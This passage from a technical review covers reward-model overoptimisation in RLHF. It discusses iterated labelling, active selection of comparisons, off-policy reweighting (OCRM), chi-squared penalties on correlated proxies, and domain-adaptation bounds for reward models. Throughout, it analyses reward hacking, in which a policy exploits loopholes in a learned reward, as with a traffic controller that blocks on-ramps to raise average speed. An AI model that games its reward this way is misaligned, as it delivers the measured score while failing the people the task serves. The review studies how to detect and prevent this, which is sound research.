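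Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, by training the policy on a frozen reward, labelling its new outputs, retraining the reward and repeating. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this schedule over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

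Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, but by the fourth round this meant four times as much data. A fairer test of policy-induced shift used only the latest round's comparisons, the same number as in the first round, and the newer labels still clearly improved the results. With the first reward model, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but with the later one it stayed positive.

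The policy also did best when every round restarted from the reference policy. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after overoptimising an early reward model, even though the later reward models were better. Correcting the reward may therefore not fix a policy that has already exploited it.

### Choosing what to label

Fresh labels are expensive, so recent work tries to learn more from fewer of them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate people's choices. Their online method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labeled comparisons, the best version of the method matched a policy whose reward model had learned from 200,000 comparisons of the starting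 policy's responses.

That version used fresh labels and also chose which pairs to label. It sampled 16 responses to each prompt and requested a label for the pair on which 100 small reward heads disagreed most. The tenfold saving therefore comes from both using current outputs and choosing pairs better, although the online method also beat the offline one without that choice. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

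Fresh labels alone did not make training stable. In earlier online methods, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, a change unrelated to the accuracy of the reward.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) goes further and has an ensemble of reward models label many of the prompts. Each model votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. The prompts with the most disagreement go to the labeller, here a fixed reward model, and the ensemble labels the rest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, AERO used 31,500 labels and reached a length-corrected win rate of 15.3% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Training directly on fresh comparisons of every prompt used 64,000 labels and reached 12.9%. Choosing prompts by disagreement worked better than choosing the same share at random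 in all three runs of a control experiment.

This signal reveals errors only where the reward models differ. If every model in the ensemble overrates the same loophole, they will all rank the response that exploits it higher, and AERO will mark that response as better without querying the labeller. Singhal and colleagues limit the damage by training the reward models only on the labeller's verdicts, but the policy still learns from the ensemble's.

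### Why more old labels may not be enough

New labels may be needed because even unlimited old ones can fall short, as Ackermann and colleagues found. Their result depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's judgements exactly.

Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the old policy writes 50 to 150 words, the best fit adds points for length, however many comparisons people provide. A policy trained on this score writes longer responses. Once they pass 200 words, the best fit to these new responses would subtract points for length, but the reward model still adds them.

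In general, let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected preference loss on the old policy's responses, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest loss on the new policy's. By definition,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ L_{\text{new}}(\theta^*)$$

More old labels bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$ rather than $\theta^*$, so its error does not vanish even with unlimited data. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. Large networks are much more flexible than the model in the example, so misspecification may explain only part of their error under policy-induced shift. The rest may come from too few comparisons of responses like the new policy's.

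### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues' remedy, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), needs no new labels. It relies on importance weighting, which turns an average over old data into an average over new data by counting each old example in proportion to how much more common it has become. For a comparison with loss $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

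where $\pi$ is the current policy. The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, but these are the same for both policies and cancel. The second cancellation assumes covariate shift.

In the loophole example, training raised the loophole's share of responses from 1% to 60%, a ratio of 60, while each ordinary response became 0.4 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives a weight of about 24 to a pair that compares the two. Such pairs make up only 2% of the old data, but after weighting they account for 48% of the total weight, which matches their share among the new policy's pairs. Training on the weighted data therefore strongly pushes the reward model to correct any errors it had been making on them.

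The formula requires that the old policy could have produced every response the new one might write. Language models satisfy this in principle because they give every token a probability above zero. In practice, a response that the old policy writes once in a billion samples will not be in the dataset, and reweighting cannot add it.

Ackermann and colleagues also bound the error of the weighted estimate $\tilde\theta$. With $N$ comparisons, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

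$$L_{\text{new}}(\tilde\theta)-L_{\text{new}}(\theta^*)\ \le\ 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $W$ is the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Both terms go to zero as $N$ goes to infinity, so the weighted estimate is consistent.

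If the factor $W$ in this guarantee doubles, $N$ must quadruple to keep the second term the same. In the loophole example, a pair of loophole responses has a weight of 60², or 3,600, so in the worst case the second term needs about 13 million times as many comparisons as it would without weighting. A more typical measure is the effective sample size, which is $N$ divided by the average squared weight. Here it is about 1,300 times smaller than $N$, although the policy has moved only 2.1 nats.

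### Retraining in stages

In theory, the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, which would take far too long. OCRM instead works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the old comparisons with equal weights, then train the policy on its scores for 100,000 responses.
2. Compute the importance weights for the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons.
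3. Train the policy on the new scores for another 100,000 responses. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the start of this stage, not from the original one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps if there is to be another stage.

At the start of each new stage, OCRM also resets the optimiser and the value network, which PPO uses to predict scores. With a 1-billion-parameter model, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary PPO on the same number of responses.

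Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem in which each action is a point on a plane. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit the true reward everywhere. As the policy changed, the model's accuracy on fresh samples fell, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining with full importance weights restored accuracy near the current policy, and after three stages the policy was close to optimal. This is direct evidence that reweighting can keep a learned reward valid, though the problem was designed to show misspecification.

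The language-model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 278,496 pairs of responses and to judge the final policies. The figures are win rates in percent against reference responses. The first row gives the mean of three runs followed by the standard deviation, and each of the other rows reports a single run.

| Policy and task | DPO | PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
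|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 57.1 ± 9.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 47.3 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3 | 64.9 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, chat | 67.6 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

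Here, DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The largest model was trained with GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO.

OCRM beat PPO in every comparison. It gained 9 to 28 points on summaries with three stages, but only about 3 points on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, OCRM's win rate on summaries was still higher, at 70.4% compared with 57.0% for PPO.

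RLP-SPG, the version of RLP that labels the policy's outputs by agreement, had a lower average than PPO in three of four comparisons, and its results varied widely between runs. It trained for 200,000 responses, so the fairest comparison is with two-stage OCRM. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own implementation because they found no public one. They chose SPG because it had done better than RLP-UML in Lang and colleagues' experiments, so they did not compare reweighting with RLP-UML, which uses an auxiliary loss on the current policy's outputs.

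### What produces the gain

The weights that worked in theory and in the toy problem are far too large for text. If a response has 50 tokens, each 1.5 times as likely under the new policy, its ratio is $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million, so a handful of such responses would dominate the loss. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. The exponent alone would reduce 640 million to about 1.02, and with the cap the weight is about 1.002. A response that has become 640 million times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.98. The retrained reward model is thus trained on almost the same loss as the original one.

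Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. But the geometric mean in this example is 1.5, so their weights are much closer to equal than the geometric mean would make them. Stronger weights did not help in their tests. On summaries with Pythia 1B, an exponent of 0.001 without the cap gave a win rate of 74.3%, and an exponent of 0.03, which turns 640 million into 1.8, gave 72.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be noise. They did not report a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether the weights matter.

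Another part of the method explains much of the improvement. In a separate single-run experiment, the results on summaries were:

| Version | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the optimiser and value network reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with a new KL reference at each stage | 67.5 |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6 |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points that three-stage OCRM gained. Two-stage OCRM beat this control by only 1.1 points, less than the usual difference between runs.

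The exponential tilt shows what moving the reference does. If each stage trains to its optimum, the policy after two stages is

$$\pi_3\ \propto\ \pi_2\,e^{\hat r_2/\beta}\ \propto\ \pi_1\,e^{(\hat r_1+\hat r_2)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the two reward models. This is the policy that a single stage would produce from the average of the two reward models with half the penalty. With the same reward model in every stage, moving the reference is therefore equivalent to weakening the KL penalty. With different reward models, it also averages their scores, as an ensemble does, and errors that they do not share partly cancel.

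A weaker penalty alone doesn't fully explain OCRM's advantage, because OCRM still outperformed ordinary PPO with the best penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tried. Averaging could explain some of the remaining gap if retraining changes the reward model's errors, even when the importance weights are nearly equal. The language-model results are good evidence for retraining in stages with a moving reference, while the evidence for importance weighting itself comes from the theory and the toy problem.

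The staged method also starts each stage from the latest policy, which Wolf and colleagues found risky. Their KL penalty was very weak, so their policies had often overoptimised badly before the next round began. OCRM has shorter stages and a much stronger penalty, which may leave the policy still able to improve.

### Keeping the policy near the labels

A KL penalty steers the policy away from unfamiliar behaviour but doesn't make the reward model more accurate on it. Practitioners usually set the penalty's strength by trial and error. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a limit from how well the learned reward matches the true one on the reference policy's behaviour.

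Under one definition, a proxy is a reward function whose scores have a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when cars drive as people do. A policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps to a highway, which sped up traffic on the highway but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

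The definition leads to a guarantee in a few steps. Rescale the true reward and the proxy so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call the results $u$ and $\hat u$. The proxy is then a mixture of the true reward and an error $e$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$\hat u=\rho\,u+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e$$

The error also has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, but a new policy can seek out behaviour where it is large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

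$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]-1$$

measures how far the new policy has moved. Averaging the mixture over the new policy's behaviour and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat u]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The true reward has improved whenever the right-hand side is positive, so Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise the proxy minus this penalty. The same inequality limits the proxy's gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For the guarantee to apply, the gain must be at least 44% of that maximum when $\rho=0.9$ and at least 87% when $\rho=0.5$, so at the lower correlation the guarantee covers only a narrow range of gains.

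The χ² divergence penalises increases in rare behaviour much more than the KL divergence does, because it averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. In the loophole example, the KL divergence is 2.1 and χ² is about 35. If the loophole had started at 0.01% instead of 1% and still reached 60%, the KL divergence would be 4.9 and χ² would be about 3,600. The average squared importance weight of a single response is $\chi^2+1$, so reweighted old labels are least useful for the policies that this penalty is designed to prevent.

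For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. A policy that controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin can give slightly less than the reference policy at every step and eventually leave the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy captures this difference, which a penalty on single actions misses. The occupancy penalty has no simple formula for a neural policy, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and uses its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancy measures.

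In the insulin task, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Optimising the proxy with no limit lowered it to −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference policy, while the χ² penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. For a language model that writes a single response, occupancy and action penalties are the same, and the choice of divergence made little difference: the gold score was 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with χ², compared with 16.4 for the reference policy and 9.2 with no penalty. These results use the strength of each penalty that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe.

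*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens the guarantee by training the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its penalty replaces $\chi^2$ with $\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat u]^2$. The subtracted term is the part of the policy's movement that follows the proxy's score. The correlation already determines how that part affects the true reward, so only the remaining movement can exploit the proxy's error. In five environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original penalty. Both methods need a value for the correlation $\rho$, and neither gives a useful guarantee for behaviour that the reference policy never produces.

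### Combining these methods with auxiliary losses

Supporters of anchoring can accept most of this case, because none of these methods rules out an auxiliary loss. Reweighting changes how much each comparison counts, and the loss on the shared encoder could simply be

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\ell_j+\lambda\,L_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

A KL or occupancy penalty changes only the policy's objective, while new labels change only the data. REED already combines new labels with its prediction task.

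Their better argument is that labels are scarce. Singhal and colleagues call the cost of preference labels the main bottleneck in training. Their methods and those of Asghari and colleagues reduce that cost but still need tens of thousands of labels, whereas REED's gains were largest with 50. Reweighting would help little with so few, because the 1,300-fold loss of effective sample size in the loophole example would reduce 50 comparisons to the equivalent of less than one. OCRM also requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that wrote it, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation. A robot's labelled clips come from many successive policies, and the weight for a 50-step clip would be the product of 50 ratios, as it is for a 50-token response.

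Limits on the policy have a different drawback, since a policy that must stay near its starting point cannot discover much better behaviour. If an auxiliary task kept the reward valid further from that point, the developer could loosen the limit.

The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues does not support loosening the limit on the policy. It depends on the correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy, so an auxiliary task that improves the reward only on new behaviour leaves both $\rho$ and the recommended penalty unchanged. To justify a looser limit, the developer would need fresh labels to check the reward on the new policy's outputs. About 400 labelled pairs are enough to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points. The same pairs could then train the reward model, so an auxiliary loss would have to improve on training with those labels alone.

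## Whether the domain adaptation bounds support anchoring

An auxiliary loss can reduce the need for fresh labels only if a reward model trained on old labels stays accurate on new behaviour. Domain adaptation theory might offer this guarantee, because it studies models that have labels for a source domain (here, the old behaviour) but not for a target domain (the new behaviour). Its main results are upper bounds on the error in the target domain.

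### The Ben-David bound

The best-known bound appears in *A theory of learning from different domains*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010). In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had applied the same idea to learned features. The bound is about classification, so suppose for now that a reward model only has to label each response good or bad. With unlimited data, every classifier $h$ satisfies

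$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+d+\lambda^*$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ are the error rates on the old and new policies' responses. The divergence $d$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of available classifiers, between how often the two disagree on old responses and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the best joint error, the lowest value of $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ that any single available classifier achieves.

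To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda^*$. Whenever $h$ is wrong about a new response, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on new responses. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old responses by at most $d$. On old responses they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

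For a reward model with a shared encoder, the available classifiers are the reward heads that could read its features. An auxiliary objective changes the features, so it can affect all three terms:

| Term | Data needed to measure it | Possible effect of an auxiliary objective |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Labels on old responses | Falls if the features improve, rises if the extra task crowds out the main one |
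| Divergence | Unlabelled responses from both policies | Falls if the task aligns old and new features, may rise otherwise |
| Best joint error $\lambda^*$ | Labels on responses from both policies | Falls if the encoder keeps what quality depends on, rises if it discards it |

The divergence can be measured with unlabelled data, because checking whether two classifiers disagree doesn't require knowing the right answer. But measuring $\lambda^*$ requires labels on the new policy's responses, which anchoring is supposed to make unnecessary.

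A large $\lambda^*$ can make the bound useless even when the divergence is zero, as in the earlier example of long, confident answers. Suppose the features record only length and tone, and both policies write only long, confident answers. The old policy's answers are right 90% of the time and the new policy's 20% of the time. The features are identical, so the divergence is zero. A head that calls every answer good has an error of 10% on the old policy and 80% on the new one. Calling every answer bad gives a higher total error, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. The bound is then 0.1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1, which guarantees nothing. If the features also recorded whether the claims were true, $\lambda^*$ would be zero.

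### Perfect alignment with a joint error of 1

Many adaptation methods train the encoder to make source and target features indistinguishable, a property called invariance. This reduces the divergence, while ordinary training reduces the source error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which both terms reach zero but the target error is 100%.

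In their example, the input is a single number $x$. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 if $x$ is above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 if $x$ is below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 is right about every input, so $\lambda^*=0$. The encoder then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions are identical. But source inputs have the label 1 when the feature is above 1/2, and target inputs have it when the feature is below 1/2. Whatever a classifier answers at a given feature value is right for one distribution and wrong for the other. The two errors therefore add up to 1 for every classifier, and $\lambda^*$ rises from 0 to 1.

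Suppose a reward model should rate a response as good if it has between 100 and 300 words. The old policy writes 50 to 150 words and the new one writes 250 to 350. An encoder that records only a response's length relative to others from the same policy produces the same features for both policies. A reward head trained on the old policy's labels learns to favor relatively long responses, even though the new policy's good responses are its relatively short ones.

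A different encoder could align the same data harmlessly by reversing the new policy's scale, so that its shortest responses match the old policy's longest. Both encoders have zero source error and zero divergence, so only labels on the new responses can show which is right.

### The cost of changing what a feature means

Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces $\lambda^*$ with a term for this kind of failure. Let $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ give the correct label under each policy, and let $\tilde d$ be a slightly different measure of divergence. Then

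$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tilde d+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}|f_{\text{old}}-f_{\text{new}}|,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}|f_{\text{old}}-f_{\text{new}}|\big\}$$

The labelling term at the end is the average difference between the two correct labels for the same input, taken over whichever policy makes it smaller. It is zero under covariate shift, as with raw text, but a flexible network can often distinguish the two policies' text, which makes the divergence large. In the length example, aligning the features reduces the divergence from 1 to 0 but raises the labelling term from 0 to 1, and the labelling term cannot be measured from unlabelled data.

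Practitioners often disregard the labelling term. In their review *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Yoo and colleagues (2022) treat it as negligible, which leaves source error and divergence to minimise. They note that the correct label rarely changes in object classification, where a photograph of a lamp shows a lamp by day or night. The assumption is less safe for a reward model's features, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

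Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, derived a bound specifically for reward models that contains no labelling term at all:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(\hat r)\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(\hat r)+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

The error is now the average probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong choice in a pair. $K$ limits how fast the score can change between similar responses, and the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the old responses would have to move to become the new ones.

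The inequality fails if a small change to a response can reverse people's preference. For example, if two responses from the old policy are at 0 and 1 on a line, the second is better, and the score is five times the position, then the reward model gives the wrong choice a probability of 0.7%. The new policy's responses are at 0.01 and 1.01, but now the first is better. The distance between the old and new responses is 0.01 and $K$ is 5, so the bound allows an error of about 3.2%, but the actual error is 99.3%. The proof compares scores but doesn't account for which response people prefer. Adding the word "not" to a response can cause this kind of reversal, because it may turn a correct answer into a false one. The bound needs an extra assumption about people's preferences, and unlabelled responses cannot confirm it.

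### When the policy improves

Alignment causes a further difficulty if the share of good responses changes, as policy training is meant to make it do. For this case, Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the joint error using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each of two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square root, $d_{\text{JS}}$, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

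Let $Y$ be the correct labels, $Z$ the features and $\hat Y$ the labels that a classifier predicts from the features. The derivation has four steps:

1. Go from the old correct labels to the new ones by way of the predictions. The triangle inequality gives $d_{\text{JS}}(Y_{\text{old}},Y_{\text{new}})\le d_{\text{JS}}(Y_{\text{old}},\hat Y_{\text{old}})+d_{\text{JS}}(\hat Y_{\text{old}},\hat Y_{\text{new}})+d_{\text{JS}}(\hat Y_{\text{new}},Y_{\text{new}})$.
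2. Predictions depend only on the features, so they cannot differ more than the features do: $d_{\text{JS}}(\hat Y_{\text{old}},\hat Y_{\text{new}})\le d_{\text{JS}}(Z_{\text{old}},Z_{\text{new}})$.
3. Under each policy, predicted and correct labels can differ in distribution only as far as the classifier makes errors: $d_{\text{JS}}(Y,\hat Y)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
4. Combine these and use $\sqrt a+\sqrt b\le\sqrt{2(a+b)}$.

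If the labels differ at least as much as the features, the result is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_{\text{old}},Y_{\text{new}})-d_{\text{JS}}(Z_{\text{old}},Z_{\text{new}})\Big)^2$$

Suppose training raises the share of good responses from 50% to 90%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions before and after training is about 0.147. With perfectly invariant features, the joint error must be at least half of that, or 7.3%, no matter how many old labels and unlabelled responses the developer has.

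Simple counting shows that the joint error in this case must be at least 40%. This is much higher than the minimum given by Zhao and colleagues, who say their bound is not necessarily the tightest. Invariant features force the classifier to call the same share of responses good under both policies. If that share is 50%, the classifier can be perfect on the old policy but must wrongly reject at least 40% of the new policy's responses. If the share is 90%, it must wrongly accept at least 40% of the old policy's responses. Any share in between splits the same 40% between the two policies.

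Experiments with digit images fit this account. Zhao and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network on pairs of datasets with different proportions of each digit. In this kind of network, the encoder learns features that make it hard for a second network to distinguish source from target data. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving.

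### Why the limit does not apply to pairs

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses. If the order within each pair is random, the better response comes first half the time under either policy, so the argument's lower bound on pairwise error is zero, which places no constraint on the reward model.

Zero error is also achievable. An encoder could identify which policy wrote a response and record only the response's percentile among that policy's answers to the same prompt. This feature would have the same distribution for every policy, yet it would rank any two responses from the same policy correctly. A reward model that used it would pass a test of accuracy on fresh samples.

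The reward would still be a poor training signal, because the median answer of an excellent policy would get the same score as the median answer of a poor one. Policy training depends on comparing new kinds of response with old ones, and this reward would not favor the better kind. Tests of an aligned reward model should therefore also use pairs that contain one response from each policy.

### Overlap and lost information

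Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019). They traced the difficulty to two causes: the source data may not cover the target inputs, and the encoder may discard information that matters more in the target than in the source.

Johansson and colleagues' example of lost information also applies to rewards. In the reward version, each response is true or false, and its tone is confident or hesitant. The old policy's true answers are all confident and its false ones hesitant, and the new policy reverses this. Each policy gives true answers half the time. If the encoder can keep only one of the two features, either choice yields perfect accuracy on the old labels and identical feature distributions for both policies. On the new policy's responses, however, the error is 0 if the encoder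 keeps truth and 100% if it keeps tone. They stress that the problem remains even though a perfect invariant feature exists. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* by Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) had already shown that covariate shift and a small divergence alone are not enough for successful adaptation.

Training for invariance can also raise $\lambda^*$ unnoticed. Fixing the encoder restricts the choice of reward heads to a subset of the classifiers that the whole network could implement. This restriction can only lower the divergence and raise the best joint error, $\lambda^*$. An encoder trained to minimise the first two terms of the Ben-David bound may therefore increase the total.

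Johansson and colleagues proposed a bound that asks for coverage instead of matching distributions:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(z)\,\ell\big]+M\,d_{\text{supp}}+\eta$$

The first term is the old loss $\ell$ with importance weights $w$ for the features $z$. The weights apply only where the density of the old data exceeds a chosen threshold. $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $d_{\text{supp}}$ is the extra probability that the new policy places on features below the threshold. The last term, $\eta$, is the extra loss when the same features should have different labels under the new policy. Every term except $\eta$ can be estimated without new labels.

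In the loophole example, 1% of the old policy's responses used the loophole. With a threshold of 0.1%, the old data cover it, so reweighting can correct the error. If the loophole had started at 0.01% and still reached 60%, it would fall below the threshold and $d_{\text{supp}}$ would be about 0.6. The reward model could then be wrong about all of the loophole responses without violating the bound.

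If the encoder is invertible, so that the input can be recovered from the features, $\eta$ is zero under covariate shift. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that $\eta$ tends to be larger for less invertible encoders, and suggest a reconstruction loss to keep it small. This is the clearest theoretical argument for a self-supervised auxiliary objective. But an invertible encoder keeps everything that distinguishes old responses from new ones, so it cannot improve the coverage. Reconstruction tasks did poorly in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which is consistent with this trade-off.

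Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which unlabelled target data reduces the number of labelled source examples needed to the usual amount for learning without a shift. Even under strong assumptions, however, the total amount of data still has to grow with the number of possible inputs, and a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses.

Alignment can also work well in practice when the theory offers no guarantee. On a standard test that places handwritten digits over photographs, Johansson and colleagues cite accuracies of over 55% with source labels alone, over 80% with unlabelled target images added, and over 95% with target labels. The photographs change the background but not the shape of each digit, so a good invariant feature is easy to find.

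### Allowing the share of good responses to change

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, offer a repair for the case in which an improving policy changes the proportion of labels. Instead of requiring old and new features to match overall, they require a match within each class:

$$P_{\text{old}}(Z\mid Y=y)=P_{\text{new}}(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every label }y$$

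For rewards, generalised label shift means that good responses have the same distribution of features under both policies, and so do bad ones, but the proportion of good to bad can change. If this condition holds, the model's error rates under the old and new policies add up to at most twice its error rate under the old policy on whichever class it handles worse.

The method estimates the new mixture from unlabelled responses. Suppose half of the old responses are good, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of good responses and 90% of bad ones. If it labels 82% of the new policy's responses as good, the true share $q$ must satisfy $0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.82$, which gives $q=0.9$. The method then reweights the old features so that good responses carry 90% of the total weight, and trains the encoder to align this reweighted mixture with the new features.

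Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this correction on 100 digit-classification tasks in which the source and target data had different label proportions. It improved the domain-adversarial network on every task, by 6.55 points on average, and the gains were larger where the proportions differed more. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target label distributions was at most 0.1, which is less than the divergence when the share of good responses rises from 50% to 90%.

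The estimate fails if the policy has learned to exploit the reward. Suppose the share of good responses is still 50%, but another 40% use a loophole whose features look just like those of good responses. The classifier again calls 82% of responses good, and the method concludes that 90% are. The features of bad responses have changed, so the condition does not hold. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that aligning the reweighted features is sufficient if good and bad responses occupy separate regions of the feature space under both policies, but developers need new labels to check for this separation.

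### Aligning a reward model with its policy

Wu and Choudhury tested alignment directly on reward models. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic head to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between source and target features, and the encoder learns to reduce it while the reward head learns from source preferences. They compared DIAL with two text-generation losses, one on the preferred source responses, as in GRM, and one on the unlabelled target text. The figures are average accuracies on target pairs, in percent:

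| Reward model | English to three other languages | Formal to informal posts | Ten labelled pairs to a full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source preferences only | 62 | 67 | 84 |
| With text generation, source | 61 | 65 | 75 |
| With text generation, target | 62 | 65 | 73 |
| DIAL | 66 | 70 | 92 |

In all three settings, alignment helped and the text-generation losses did not. In a fourth setting, transferring from fragments of student essays to full essays, both text-generation losses did about as well as DIAL. So in three of these four settings, training on target text was not enough to carry preferences over to it.

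In the three settings in the table, the target data consist of both responses from each preference pair, so half are preferred responses, as in the source. This built-in match favours alignment. Wu and Choudhury also acknowledge a shortcut like the one in the length example. If the source task is to find the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find the fruit among vegetables, the encoder can align fruits with vegetables and the head can learn to prefer whatever is not a fruit.

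DIAL was then applied to policy-induced shift. A Gemma policy was trained with PPO on 227 prompts, some of which it should answer and others refuse. After every pass through the prompts, the policy wrote one new response to each, and DIAL aligned the reward model's features for these responses with its features for the old preference data. The true reward was the policy's accuracy in answering or refusing, as judged by a larger model. Over three runs, the policy improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model, and it did better on held-out prompts.

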